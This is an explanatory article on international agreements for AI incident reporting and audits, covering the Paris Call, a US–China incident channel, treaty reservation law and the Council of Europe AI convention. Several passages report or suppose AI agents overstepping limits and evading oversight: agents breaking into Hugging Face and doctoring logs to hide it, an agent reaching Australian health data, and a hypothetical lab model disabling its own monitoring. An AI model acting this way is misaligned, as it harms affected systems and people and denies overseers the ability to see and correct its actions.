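# Uniform core provisions in international agreements on AI incident reporting and audits

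## What these agreements are and where they stand

International agreements on AI incident reporting and audits are commitments, mostly between governments, to warn one another when an advanced AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, and to let outsiders examine such systems and the companies that build them. They are recent and, so far, loose. As of December 2026, the two most important are the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that six states and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, and a communication channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up. Neither is a treaty, unlike the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and neither yet requires anyone to report specific kinds of events by a set deadline.

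Governments that want more than this have to decide how much of an agreement must be the same for every member. They could hold every member to one definition of a reportable incident. Letting each member write its own definition makes an agreement easier to join, but then one government may issue a warning when another does not only because their definitions differ.

### Two duties and three layers

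Incident notification is a duty to tell another government or an international body about an AI incident within a set time. Events in 2026 made the idea urgent. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents, which were built with OpenAI's models, doctored log files to conceal what they had done. The Australian government has since reported that one of OpenAI's agents got into a website holding its health data.

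A government that suffers such a breach sees an intrusion from abroad, and its own records may not show whether a foreign company lost control of a program or a foreign state launched an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it is unclear how the United States or China would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country. Prompt notice from the other government would at least be a start.

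Audit access is the right of an outside evaluator or inspector to examine a model, its records or its developer's facilities, or to interview the developer's staff. An evaluator might test whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon, read the developer's own test results, or interview the engineers who ran the tests. Audit access is a heavier burden on a company than incident reporting, because it applies even when nothing has gone wrong and exposes trade secrets and security arrangements to outsiders. Auditors may find incidents that the developer never reported, and incident reports help auditors decide where to look.

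The duties to report incidents and to allow audits can each apply at three levels, which public discussion often confuses. If an AI agent from a developer in one country gets into a hospital network in another, the developer has to notice and then tell its own regulator. Domestic law, such as the European Union's AI Act, governs this step. The government then decides whether the event is serious enough to pass on, and if so, its contact point (the national office that sends and receives notifications at any hour) tells the other government. Some fields add a report to an international body. After a nuclear accident with effects across borders, for example, a state informs the International Atomic Energy Agency, which informs other states. Audits have the same three levels, as the evaluator may answer to a national regulator, a foreign government, or an international inspectorate like the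 one that visits chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A pledge by companies to share alerts puts no duty on governments. Two governments can set up a hotline, but it does not oblige companies to report incidents, and a government cannot pass on what its companies never told it. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other.

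### How one duty becomes three

Suppose three states join a treaty whose only operative provision requires each to notify the others promptly of serious AI incidents. The treaty does not define "serious". Officials in state A take it to mean major physical or economic harm. Those in state B take it to mean an autonomous agent entering computer systems without permission. Those in state C take it to mean a research accident, in which a model under development behaves in a way its makers did not expect.

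Over the following year, the same three kinds of events occur in each state. A criminal gang uses AI to shut down a hospital, a company's agent enters a foreign database without causing damage, and a model in a laboratory disables its own monitoring. State A reports only the hospital attack, State B only the database entry, and State C only the disabled monitoring. All three governments believe they have complied with the treaty, but anyone comparing their reports would wrongly conclude that the three countries had different problems.

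Specialists who spoke to VOA about the US–China channel suggested similar readings of "serious". Triolo said unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would probably be grounds for notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI.

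Treaty lawyers have terms for the parts of this problem. A *party* is a state or organisation bound by a treaty that is in force for it; a state that has only signed is often not yet a party. The *trigger* is the condition that makes notification compulsory, and in the example one undefined word covers three different triggers. A *reservation* is a statement by which a state, on joining a treaty, excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision as it applies to that state. A *treaty option* is a choice that the treaty offers and a party takes up by formal declaration; a treaty might, for instance, let each party choose between a 24-hour and a 72-hour deadline. The *uniform core* is the set of provisions that every party must apply in the same form, with no reservations or options.

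States A, B and C made no reservations and exercised no options. Their treaty has the same wording for every party but almost no uniform core, because that wording leaves so much undecided. An openly declared reservation would have done less damage, since the other parties could have read it.

### The Paris Call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened about 50 heads of government, company executives and researchers, most of them by video, on 9 November 2026. The resulting text covers both incident reporting and audits, but its choice of verbs makes some clauses stronger promises than others.

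In the Dutch government's published copy of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, make firm commitments to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Their commitment to outside evaluation is qualified twice. They will support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently admits one evaluator for a week could plausibly say that it already complies.

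The language on incidents is strong in general terms but weak in the details. Signatories declare themselves committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning. However, they only "recognize the value" of aligning on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control over AI and other warning signs. The same wording applies to exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Signatories do not promise to classify incidents in the same way. The text distinguishes some of the layers, mentioning sharing between companies and government, between governments, and between AI companies. It contains no trigger, deadline or contact point, and it names no international body to receive the reports.

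Signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, but "competent national authorities" establish or recognise those standards, so they could differ from one state to the next. However, the signatories do agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, so that readers can compare them, and to create a public repository. This is the closest the Call comes to a uniform rule, although whoever publishes a finding presumably also decides what counts as sensitive. Governments also commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, which gives regulators another way to learn of an incident when a company does not report it.

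Even the published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine states and nine companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups. The Canadian count of states is correct. A German news agency report, dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, drew on information from the Élysée, the French president's office, and gave the same six. It also listed the eight foreign countries whose leaders took part: the five signatories other than France, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Those eight and France are the nine states on the Dutch list, so the Dutch government seems to have published the attendance list as the list of signatories.

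Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that Tokyo had decided not to sign because no particular approach should be prejudged at this stage, according to elbalad.news' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The company lists are the same except that the Canadian one includes Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026) also counted ten companies. The declaration is still open to new endorsements, so the number may grow.

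The wording also varies between signatories' copies. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in the Dutch copy, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian copy omits verification. Verification, meaning checks on whether a signatory does what it promised, is probably the most contentious subject on the list. A treaty normally has a depositary, an office that keeps the authentic text and the record of who has joined, but a declaration that each signatory posts on its own website does not.

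The United States, represented by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, took part but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the Call lacked enforcement power, and noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Libnanews found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the Élysée's communiqué (*International security of the AI*, 2026), and BetaKit could not say how anyone would enforce the commitments (*Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

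### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have a separate arrangement, and even less of it is written down. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that American officials announced plans for an incident line before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government described the result in its own statement. China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to open a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The Associated Press described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

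The White House account was similar but called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", and said the leaders had agreed on that term. The Chinese statement kept "AI". The difference may only reflect presidential preference, but if an agreement's trigger ever used "SI", the parties could easily dispute whether a modest but destructive program counts as superintelligence.

Neither statement, as reported, defines an incident, names the office on each side that would send and answer messages, or sets a deadline for sending them. Stephen Wu, an investment-fund founder quoted in The Straits Times before the November talks, wanted to know whether the agreement would define an incident, since the theft of a model, a break-in carried out with AI and a market crash could all qualify. He also wanted to know who would staff each end of the line. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, working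 through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Sisson thought an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders. A working channel would probably need both routes and a rule for which incidents go to each.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be a form of cooperation on audits, but it would not give either side access to the other's models. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December 2026 that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with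 AI, but Voice of America later found no written statement from the talks that included this agreement. As far as the public record shows, the channel still has no trigger, named offices or deadline.

Expectations were low from the start. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Chan thought an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Triolo saw more promise in the channel itself, which could stay useful in periods of tension if the two sides can protect the sensitive information shared through it.

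### A call for a global framework

The layer that connects governments to an international body is the least developed of the three. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The Secretary-General cannot bind states, so his call creates no duty to report incidents or admit auditors. Its main practical effect may be to give negotiators a deadline.

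Other governments have plans for the same period. Libnanews reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who attended the Paris meeting without signing, wants to make AI a top priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said Japan would host an international AI summit as soon as possible. Without some agreement on common terms, these efforts could easily produce three more texts, each with its own definition.

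### What uniformity buys, and its price

One argument for identical provisions is that they make reports comparable. If every party reports the same kinds of event in the same form, analysts can combine the reports and notice when failures in different countries resemble each other. The Paris signatories accept this reasoning for evaluations, which is why they promise a standardised format. Uniform rules also close gaps. Where definitions differ, a developer can run its riskiest exercises in the country with the narrowest definition, and an incident there can go unreported without any official breaking a promise.

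Companies have a further reason to like a single rule, because it leaves them one compliance task instead of possibly dozens. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the leaders of the G7 group of large democracies in 2026 for an international forum that "establishes globally accepted standards for testing", SecurityWeek reported. His request is evidence that a large developer wants uniformity, but it gives little indication of how strict he would like the rule to be. A weak standard that every country accepts would reduce a company's paperwork just as much as a demanding one.

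One drawback of fixed provisions is that they can reduce membership, since any state that dislikes one can stay out. Japan declined even a heavily hedged declaration, saying it was too early to settle on an approach, and Takaichi also stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. One refusal is weak evidence for a general rule, and the American and Chinese absences are weaker evidence than they seem, since wording may have had nothing to do with them. Still, fewer states in Paris would presumably have accepted a text with firm triggers and compulsory audits.

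Uniform provisions are also slow to change because every party has to accept the new version, and AI develops faster than treaty conferences can respond. The Paris signatories want evaluation methods that keep pace with advances in the models, but a test written into a treaty in 2026 might be useless by the time the treaty came into force. Nobody yet knows whether a reporting trigger based on harm, unauthorised access or unexpected behaviour in the laboratory would catch the incidents that matter, and states that try different triggers could learn from each other.

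That last argument has a limit, however. States A, B and C ran such an experiment by accident and learned nothing from it, because their reports had no common form and none of them knew which trigger the others were using. If they had agreed to use a shared reporting form and publish their triggers, their disagreement over the word "serious" would have produced usable evidence.

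## How reservations and declarations change what a state owes

Even with exact definitions, States A, B and C might not have owed the same duties, because a state may make reservations when it joins a treaty. The main rules on reservations are in Articles 19 to 23 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). The United States has never joined the convention, but governments generally accept it as an authoritative statement of the law. Most of its rules on reservations apply only where a treaty has no rule of its own, so they will apply to an AI agreement that leaves the subject out.

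The Convention leaves several questions open. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted the Convention, adopted the *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* to address them (Centre for International Law, 2011). The Guide does not bind states, and the Commission's members agreed early on not to change the Convention's provisions.

### When a state may reserve

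Suppose twenty states conclude a treaty on AI incidents. Its central clause requires each party to notify all the others within 24 hours of an incident that meets the trigger, and a later clause gives outside evaluators access to frontier models. State R wants to join without being bound by the notification clause.

Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may make a reservation when it signs, ratifies or otherwise joins a treaty, unless the treaty prohibits that reservation or permits only certain others. If neither exception applies, the reservation must still be compatible with the treaty's "object and purpose".

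The Convention does not define "object and purpose". Under the Guide, a reservation fails the test if it affects an essential element of the treaty in a way that impairs the treaty's reason for existing (*raison d'être*). The main evidence of a treaty's purpose is its terms, particularly the title and preamble, so wording that looks ceremonial can decide whether a reservation passes. If the twenty states call their treaty a convention on the notification of AI incidents, R's reservation removes the treaty's purpose and almost certainly fails. If they call it a convention on cooperation in AI and make notification one chapter of eight, R can argue that most of the treaty survives.

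Audit access is more vulnerable to reservations. According to the Guide, a reservation to a monitoring provision is not incompatible in itself, but it becomes so if the provision is essential to the treaty's reason for existing. R could therefore probably use a reservation to refuse inspections under a treaty whose declared aim is early warning, at least if the inspectors only check that parties report.

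Each party judges for itself whether a reservation is valid, and a court can settle the question only if the states have accepted its jurisdiction. The depositary checks the form of a reservation and passes it on. A doubtful reservation can therefore stand as long as nobody brings a case.

Under Article 23 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state must put a reservation in writing and send it to the other contracting states and to any state entitled to join the treaty. If it makes the reservation when signing a treaty that still needs ratification, it must confirm the reservation when it ratifies. It cannot add a reservation later unless the treaty allows it or no other contracting state opposes it. Under Article 22, it may withdraw a reservation at any time without other states' consent, unless the treaty says otherwise.

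### What silence and objection do

Under Article 20, a state accepts a reservation if it does not object within twelve months of learning of it, or by the day it joins the treaty if that is later. One acceptance is enough to make R a contracting state. All nineteen other states would have to object in time to prevent that, so R will almost certainly become one.

R's obligations can then vary from one party to the next. The table shows the outcome between R and one other party, assuming the reservation is valid and works in both directions.

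| Other party's response | R refuses to notify at all | R changes the deadline from 24 to 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, or stays silent | Neither owes the other a notice | Each owes the other a notice within 72 hours |
| Objects, but keeps treaty relations | Neither owes the other a notice | Neither deadline applies between them |
| Objects and refuses treaty relations | No part of the treaty applies between them | No part of the treaty applies between them |

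Objecting to R's refusal to notify has the same effect as accepting it, unless the objecting state is willing to give up the whole treaty with R. Objecting to the longer deadline may leave a state worse off than accepting it, since the state loses the 72-hour promise without getting the 24-hour one back. In *The Oxford Guide to Treaties Symposium* (2012), a discussion on the international law blog Opinio Juris, one contributor wrote that these rules "leave much to be desired", at least in clarity and certainty. An objection still records a legal view, which a court might later take into account. In either case, the other nineteen states owe one another what they owed before.

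An AI treaty could easily fall under an exception. If only a few states negotiated a treaty and each consented on condition that it apply in full to all of them, a reservation requires acceptance by every party. A treaty among the four or five states with the most advanced developers might qualify, which would give each of them a veto over the others' reservations. Under the Guide, a "reservation" to a bilateral treaty is a request to renegotiate it, so if Washington and Beijing turned their incident channel into a treaty, neither could exempt itself from part of it by reservation.

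A reservation to a treaty that founds an international organisation takes effect only if that organisation's competent organ accepts it. Such a reservation can go unused for a long time. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved a right to leave that no other member has. In January 2026 it announced that it had left. NPR's *The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22* (2026) reported that the terms required a year's notice and payment of all dues, and that the United States gave the notice but refused to pay the $278 million it owed for 2024–2025. WHO's principal legal officer said that the other members would have to decide whether the withdrawal was effective.

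### Declarations that are reservations in disguise

In an interpretive declaration, a state says how it reads a provision without claiming to change the provision's legal effect. States that want to escape scrutiny have a reason to call a reservation a "clarification" or "understanding", so the Convention's definition of a reservation covers any qualifying statement "however phrased or named". The Guide's test is the legal effect the state is trying to produce.

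Suppose the AI treaty defines a reportable incident as unauthorised access by an AI agent to computer systems in another state. One party declares that it understands "access" to include failed attempts. That is an interpretation, and the other parties may agree or disagree with it. Another party declares that it understands the definition not to cover agents run by its armed forces. Nothing in the definition supports that reading, so the statement is a reservation. A third party declares that it will publish an annual summary instead of sending the required notices within 24 hours, and that it considers the two equivalent. This is also a reservation under the International Law Commission's Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties, which covers offers to perform a duty by other means that the state considers equivalent.

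A ban on reservations makes it harder to tell reservations from declarations. When a treaty has such a ban, the Guide presumes that a statement is not a reservation, but a reader can rebut this by showing that the statement would exclude or change a duty. The presumption is fair to governments acting in good faith, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who suspects that a declaration is really a reservation.

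A state that says nothing about another state's interpretation has not thereby approved it, but twelve months' silence counts as acceptance of a valid reservation. If a reservation is labelled as an interpretation, officials may let the year run out and so accept a change they would have opposed if they had recognised it. The Guide allows any contracting state to "recharacterise" a declaration by announcing that it will treat it as a reservation. A government that wants to protect a uniform core would therefore need someone to read every declaration as it arrives.

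### Cutting an invalid reservation away

If a state's reservation fails the object-and-purpose test, the state might drop out of the treaty, since it never agreed to join without the reservation. Or the reservation alone might disappear, leaving the state with every duty in the treaty (lawyers call this severance).

Under the Guide, an invalid reservation has no legal effect, whether or not anyone objects to it. The reserving state remains bound by the treaty without the benefit of the reservation, unless it has said that it does not intend to be or other evidence shows this. It may also announce at any time that it does not intend to stay on those terms. If a treaty's monitoring body finds a reservation invalid, a state that wants to leave for that reason should say so within twelve months.

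Edward Swaine, a law professor at George Washington University, discussed the objections to severance in his contribution to the same 2012 symposium (Swaine (2012), in *The Oxford Guide to Treaties Symposium*). Two other contributors had asked whether severance was compatible with state consent and with winning US Senate approval. For example, if senators approve an AI treaty only on condition that it excludes military laboratories, and a tribunal then removes the exclusion, the United States owes something the Senate refused. The legal scholar Ryan Goodman had argued in 2002 that consent supports severance, because a state that has gone to the trouble of joining a treaty will often prefer losing a reservation to losing its membership.

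Which of them is right depends on how much the reserved point mattered to the state. A government might give up a minor reservation about paperwork with little objection. But a reservation about access to unreleased models or military systems may have been the reason it could join, and the Guide would let it leave.

### Twenty parties and 380 duties

If each of the treaty's twenty parties must notify the other nineteen, there are 20 × 19 = 380 one-way duties to notify. Suppose five parties make valid reservations excluding the clause, and those reservations also release the other fifteen from notifying the five. The five no longer owe 95 duties (5 × 19), and the fifteen no longer owe the five 75 (15 × 5). That leaves the duties the fifteen owe one another, 15 × 14 = 210, or 55% of the original number.

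That is the result under the general rule in Article 21, but the Guide makes an exception for duties that do not depend on reciprocity, either by their nature or because of the treaty's purpose. The other parties still owe those duties. It seems plausible that a duty to warn is of this kind when its purpose is to protect the public. If so, the fifteen must still notify everyone, and 285 duties remain (15 × 19), or 75%. An AI treaty could remove the doubt by stating that parties owe notice regardless of reservations by others.

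The protection a treaty gives depends on which states make reservations, so neither percentage measures it. Suppose the five reserving states host all the frontier developers, and 95 of every 100 incidents that call for a warning begin at those companies. The treaty then covers only five incidents in 100, whether 210 or 285 duties remain. If instead the five host no such developers and see only one incident in 100, the treaty covers 99, although the number of reservations is the same. A more useful measure would weight each state by the number of incidents it is likely to learn of first.

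The assumption that incidents begin in the developer's state is too strict, because people can run a downloaded model anywhere. A state whose hospital network an agent has entered will learn of it directly and can warn others. But that state cannot tell them what the developer knows, such as whether the agent is still running or which other systems it has reached. Without the five states, some warnings would therefore still arrive, but they would be late and incomplete.

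Severance changes the figures only if the five states accept it. If a tribunal finds their reservations invalid and they remain parties, all 380 duties apply again. If they respond to that finding by announcing that they will not remain without their reservations, fifteen parties and 210 duties are left.

### Why reciprocity does little for a warning duty

In a trade treaty, the two-way effect of a reservation gives states a reason not to make one. If R keeps a tariff on imported steel that it would otherwise have to cut, its partners can keep the corresponding tariff on R's exports. R's exporters then lose sales and complain to their own government, and the partners recover some of what they lost.

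Applied to warnings, the same mechanism entitles R's neighbour to keep quiet when one of the neighbour's companies loses control of an agent that is heading for R's power grid. The neighbour gains nothing by keeping quiet, and the harm falls on the grid's customers, who had no part in R's decision, and possibly on people in other countries to which the agent spreads. The threat of silence is also weak where R has the frontier developers and its neighbour has none, because the neighbour will seldom have a warning that R needs.

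Reciprocity could still give two states that both host such developers some reason to comply. The United States and China each have reason to want early warning of the other's accidents, and a government that refused to send warnings might fear receiving none. But withholding warnings in return would harm the public during an emergency, so officials may hesitate to do so.

### Reservations to the International Health Regulations

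The International Health Regulations (2005) are WHO's rules for detecting, reporting and responding to the spread of disease, including a duty to report potential international threats within 24 hours. Under WHO's constitution, such regulations take effect for every member that does not reject them or make a reservation within a set period. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Health Regulations (2005)* lists statements by only four of the 196 parties, and these statements are of different legal types.

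China named its national focal point, the office that communicates with WHO, and described the domestic law it was revising. These statements explained how China would carry out its duties but did not change them. India, by contrast, reserved the right to treat a whole country as infected with yellow fever after any notified case, and to continue until there was definite evidence of eradication. This may slightly discourage reporting, since a government that notifies WHO of one local outbreak can expect India to restrict travellers from its entire territory. An AI treaty could have the same problem if parties reserved a right to block all of a country's AI services after one report.

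Türkiye stated that it would apply the Regulations in the Turkish Straits in line with a 1936 convention and its own 1998 maritime traffic rules, including "any future revisions". Greece objected that this would subject the Regulations to "ill-defined national modifications", and Türkiye replied that it had merely described the state of affairs. The exchange ended in May 2007 without either state changing its position. Greece had a point about future revisions, because the Guide allows a reservation that protects specific domestic rules only if those rules are in force when the state makes it. The reservation also must not affect an essential element of the treaty.

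The American statement matters most for AI because the United States has a federal system and many of the leading developers. In January 2007 it reserved the right to assume its obligations in a way consistent with "fundamental principles of federalism". The federal government would carry out the duties on core capacities, meaning the surveillance, laboratories and other means of detecting and responding to outbreaks, only to the extent that it had jurisdiction. Where the U.S. states had jurisdiction, it would bring the duties to their notice "with a favorable recommendation".

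Under that reservation, the federal government has met its duty once it has made the recommendation. Without it, the United States would have been in breach if Ohio or Texas had failed to build the required capacity, because under Article 27 of the Convention a party may not use its internal law as an excuse for not performing a treaty. The reservation did not expressly change the duty to notify WHO, but officials cannot report outbreaks that go undetected.

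The United States added three "understandings" to its acceptance of the International Health Regulations. One enlarged the duty to notify by reading it to cover biological, chemical and radiological releases, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Another was that the Regulations give private persons no rights that they can enforce in court. The other comes closest to a reservation. Article 9 requires a state to tell WHO "as far as practicable" about health risks it learns of outside its territory, and the United States declared that no notice would be practicable if it undermined the effectiveness of its armed forces. The loose wording made that claim possible, and a duty to report AI incidents "as far as practicable" would invite a similar declaration about military or intelligence systems.

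Iran objected in June 2007. It argued that the federalism reservation allowed American states to avoid full compliance and undermined the Regulations because their implementation depends largely on the core capacities. It added that most participants in the negotiations had rejected both the exclusion for armed forces and the interpretation concerning deliberate releases.

Iran's objection, the only one to the American reservation in the Dutch record, had no legal effect. Under the Regulations, a reservation stands unless one third of the states object within six months, which would take 66 objections with today's 196 parties. The World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2022) keeps this procedure. If enough states object and the reserving state does not withdraw its reservation, the Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, can refuse it by majority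 as incompatible with the Regulations' object and purpose. According to AMP EID's *International Health Regulations (IHR) 2005*, the Regulations came into force for the United States on 18 July 2007, six months and a day after the American note and about a month later than for most states.

This procedure is better than the Vienna default in one respect, because it produces one answer for all parties instead of a separate answer for each pair of states. It also sets a high threshold, which one objecting state cannot meet alone.

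The reservation's practical effect is harder to determine. *The International Health Regulations and the U.S* (2024), from the American health policy organisation KFF, described a country that took part fully, with a focal point monitoring communications at all hours and a voluntary outside evaluation in 2016. KFF also noted that no mechanism exists to enforce the Regulations. This weakens the comparison, since a state with nothing to fear from non-compliance has little need to use its reservation. The reservation's present effect is even less certain since the US health department (HHS) announced on 22 January, in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), that the country had left the WHO.

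### Price of membership or hollow consent

Swaine's 2006 article *Reserving* defends reservations. According to Opinio Juris' *Swaine on Treaty Reservations* (2006), its central thesis is that reservations benefit the states that do not make them, often in ways that go unnoticed. More states join, and the other parties can agree on more ambitious duties because they do not have to weaken the text for the most reluctant states. A reservation also gives the other parties information that States A, B and C never gave one another. If R excludes incidents in military laboratories, the others know that its silence does not mean no such incidents occurred.

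Critics reply that the fifteen states consented to a treaty in which twenty would warn one another, and that they have little power to insist on this once other states make reservations. It also matters which duties states reserve against. *Avoiding Obligation*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* on human rights treaties, argues that governments make reservations to escape duties that would have real consequences for them, and links the practice to existing domestic law and to the likelihood that domestic courts will enforce the treaty. If AI agreements follow the same pattern, a state with no AI developers will accept the notification clause in full, while a state with several developers and courts that would enforce the clause will make a reservation to it.

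The evidence can also support Swaine, since a government that intended to ignore a treaty would not need a reservation. Human rights treaties are an imperfect guide because they mainly protect a state's own residents, while a warning protects foreigners.

Much of the disagreement over reservations is about what reluctant states would do if they could not make any. If the AI treaty bans reservations and five states stay out, the fifteen members have 210 duties to notify one another. If it allows reservations and the five join without the notification clause, the total rises to 285, provided the fifteen must still notify the five. All 75 extra duties are to warn states that refuse to send warnings themselves. The fifteen would also gain whatever else the five accept, such as contact points and a common reporting form.

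But allowing reservations may lead more states to make them. If three of the fifteen do, 228 duties remain (12 × 19), still more than under the ban. If four do, 209 remain, which is fewer than under the ban. On the reciprocal count, if even one does, 182 remain (14 × 13), also fewer than under the ban.

Helfer's *Not Fully Committed* (*Yale Journal of International Law*, 2006) linked reservations to risk and treaty design. On this view, a reservation is one form of insurance for a government worried about an open-ended promise. A right to withdraw on notice or a temporary exemption might reassure the same government and leave the duty to warn intact in the meantime.

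For incident warnings, which states make reservations should matter more than how many do. Banning reservations to the notification clause is a small risk if it keeps out five states without frontier developers, since they would have had few warnings to send. But if the ban keeps out the only state whose companies could cause the incident, the other parties lose that state's contact point and reporting form and gain no warnings, because the state would not have sent any under its reservation either.

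## The Council of Europe AI convention as a test case

A treaty can avoid the problems that reservations cause by forbidding them, and the Council of Europe came close to doing so in the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties promise to keep activities involving an AI system, from its design to its retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention is not yet in force, but its text is final, and three signatories have already shown how much its parties could differ.

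The certified text of the convention contains the binding provisions (Council of Europe, 2024). An explanatory report records what the drafters had in mind but is not an authoritative interpretation of the text (Council of Europe, 2024).

### The one permitted reservation

Article 34 permits only one reservation, under the federal clause of Article 33. That clause offers every federal state much the same right that the United States reserved under the International Health Regulations. Where the constituent states hold the power to legislate on a provision and the constitution does not oblige them to use it, the federal government need only recommend the provision to them. Because the clause is part of the treaty, a federal state can use it without any other party's consent, provided the convention still applies to its central government. The drafters wanted as many states as possible to be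 able to join, and accepted that "some variations in coverage" might follow.

How much the clause would excuse depends on each country's constitution. The United States, Canada and Switzerland have signed and could make the reservation when they ratify, though none had made it by October 2026. If the power to regulate AI developers belonged to the American states, the federal government would have to do little more than recommend the convention's provisions to them. But Congress can regulate trade between the states, and a company that sells a model nationwide is engaged in that trade. Other parties could therefore argue that the power is federal and that the reservation excuses very little.

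### What each party promises about companies

Article 3, which sets the convention's scope, leaves parties much more room to differ. Public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf, come under the convention automatically. For all other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose, and must declare how it will do so. It can either apply Chapters II to VI, which hold nearly all the substantive duties, to these actors or take "other appropriate measures".

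Because the treaty itself offers this choice, the ban on reservations does not apply, and the other parties have no reservation to object to. Each party must at least declare publicly which route it has taken. According to the explanatory report, however, the second route need not involve new legislation, and voluntary measures may be enough. A party may also amend its declaration at any time. The drafters expected states on the second route to develop their approach over the years, but nothing in Article 3 stops a party from moving from full application to voluntary measures.

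Only three signatories had made this declaration by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty record (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Norway will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors without qualification. The EU will apply the same chapters "through the implementation of" its AI Act, and adds that other EU law may contribute. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which its declaration does not name.

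Suppose a company sells software that private clinics use to decide which patients to see first. The convention binds only states, so the company's duties always come from domestic law or policy. Norway's declaration commits the government to measures that make companies identify and document risks, monitor for harm and, where appropriate, test a system before its first use. Patients must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and to complain to an authority. Norway can choose the form of these measures and rely on existing laws, but anyone can compare Norwegian law with the convention's chapters to see whether something is missing.

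In the EU, the company would read the AI Act, which is far more detailed than the convention. The Act ties many of its duties to systems it classes as high-risk, whereas the convention has no such classes and covers any system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If the clinic software fell outside the high-risk class, the EU would have to rely on other laws, such as those on data protection, to keep its promise. The EU declaration is also narrower than Norway's. It covers private actors who place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the Union, but does not mention those who only develop them there.

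The company would learn nothing about its duties from Ukraine's declaration. It might face a statute, official guidance or a voluntary code. Another government that suspected Ukraine of doing too little could judge Ukraine's efforts only against the convention's general object and purpose.

### Security, defence and research

Other exemptions in Article 3 require no declaration. The convention excludes matters of national defence for all parties. The drafters took that wording from the Council's founding statute, which has always excluded defence from the organisation's work. The national security exemption is instead left to each party, which "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its own security interests, whoever carries them out. Each government therefore decides what the exemption covers and has no duty to tell the others when it relies on it. If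 an agent built for an intelligence service escaped into a foreign hospital's network, the responsible government could treat the incident as a security matter and not report it, and the other parties could not tell from its silence whether any incident had occurred.

Exempt activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The convention covers the civilian use of systems that also serve security purposes, and it covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

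This exemption resulted from the EU's position rather than an American request, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study that drew on seven interviews, several of them with people who took part in the negotiations. American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security agencies. EU member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, so they gave the European Commission no mandate to negotiate on it, and the Americans gave way.

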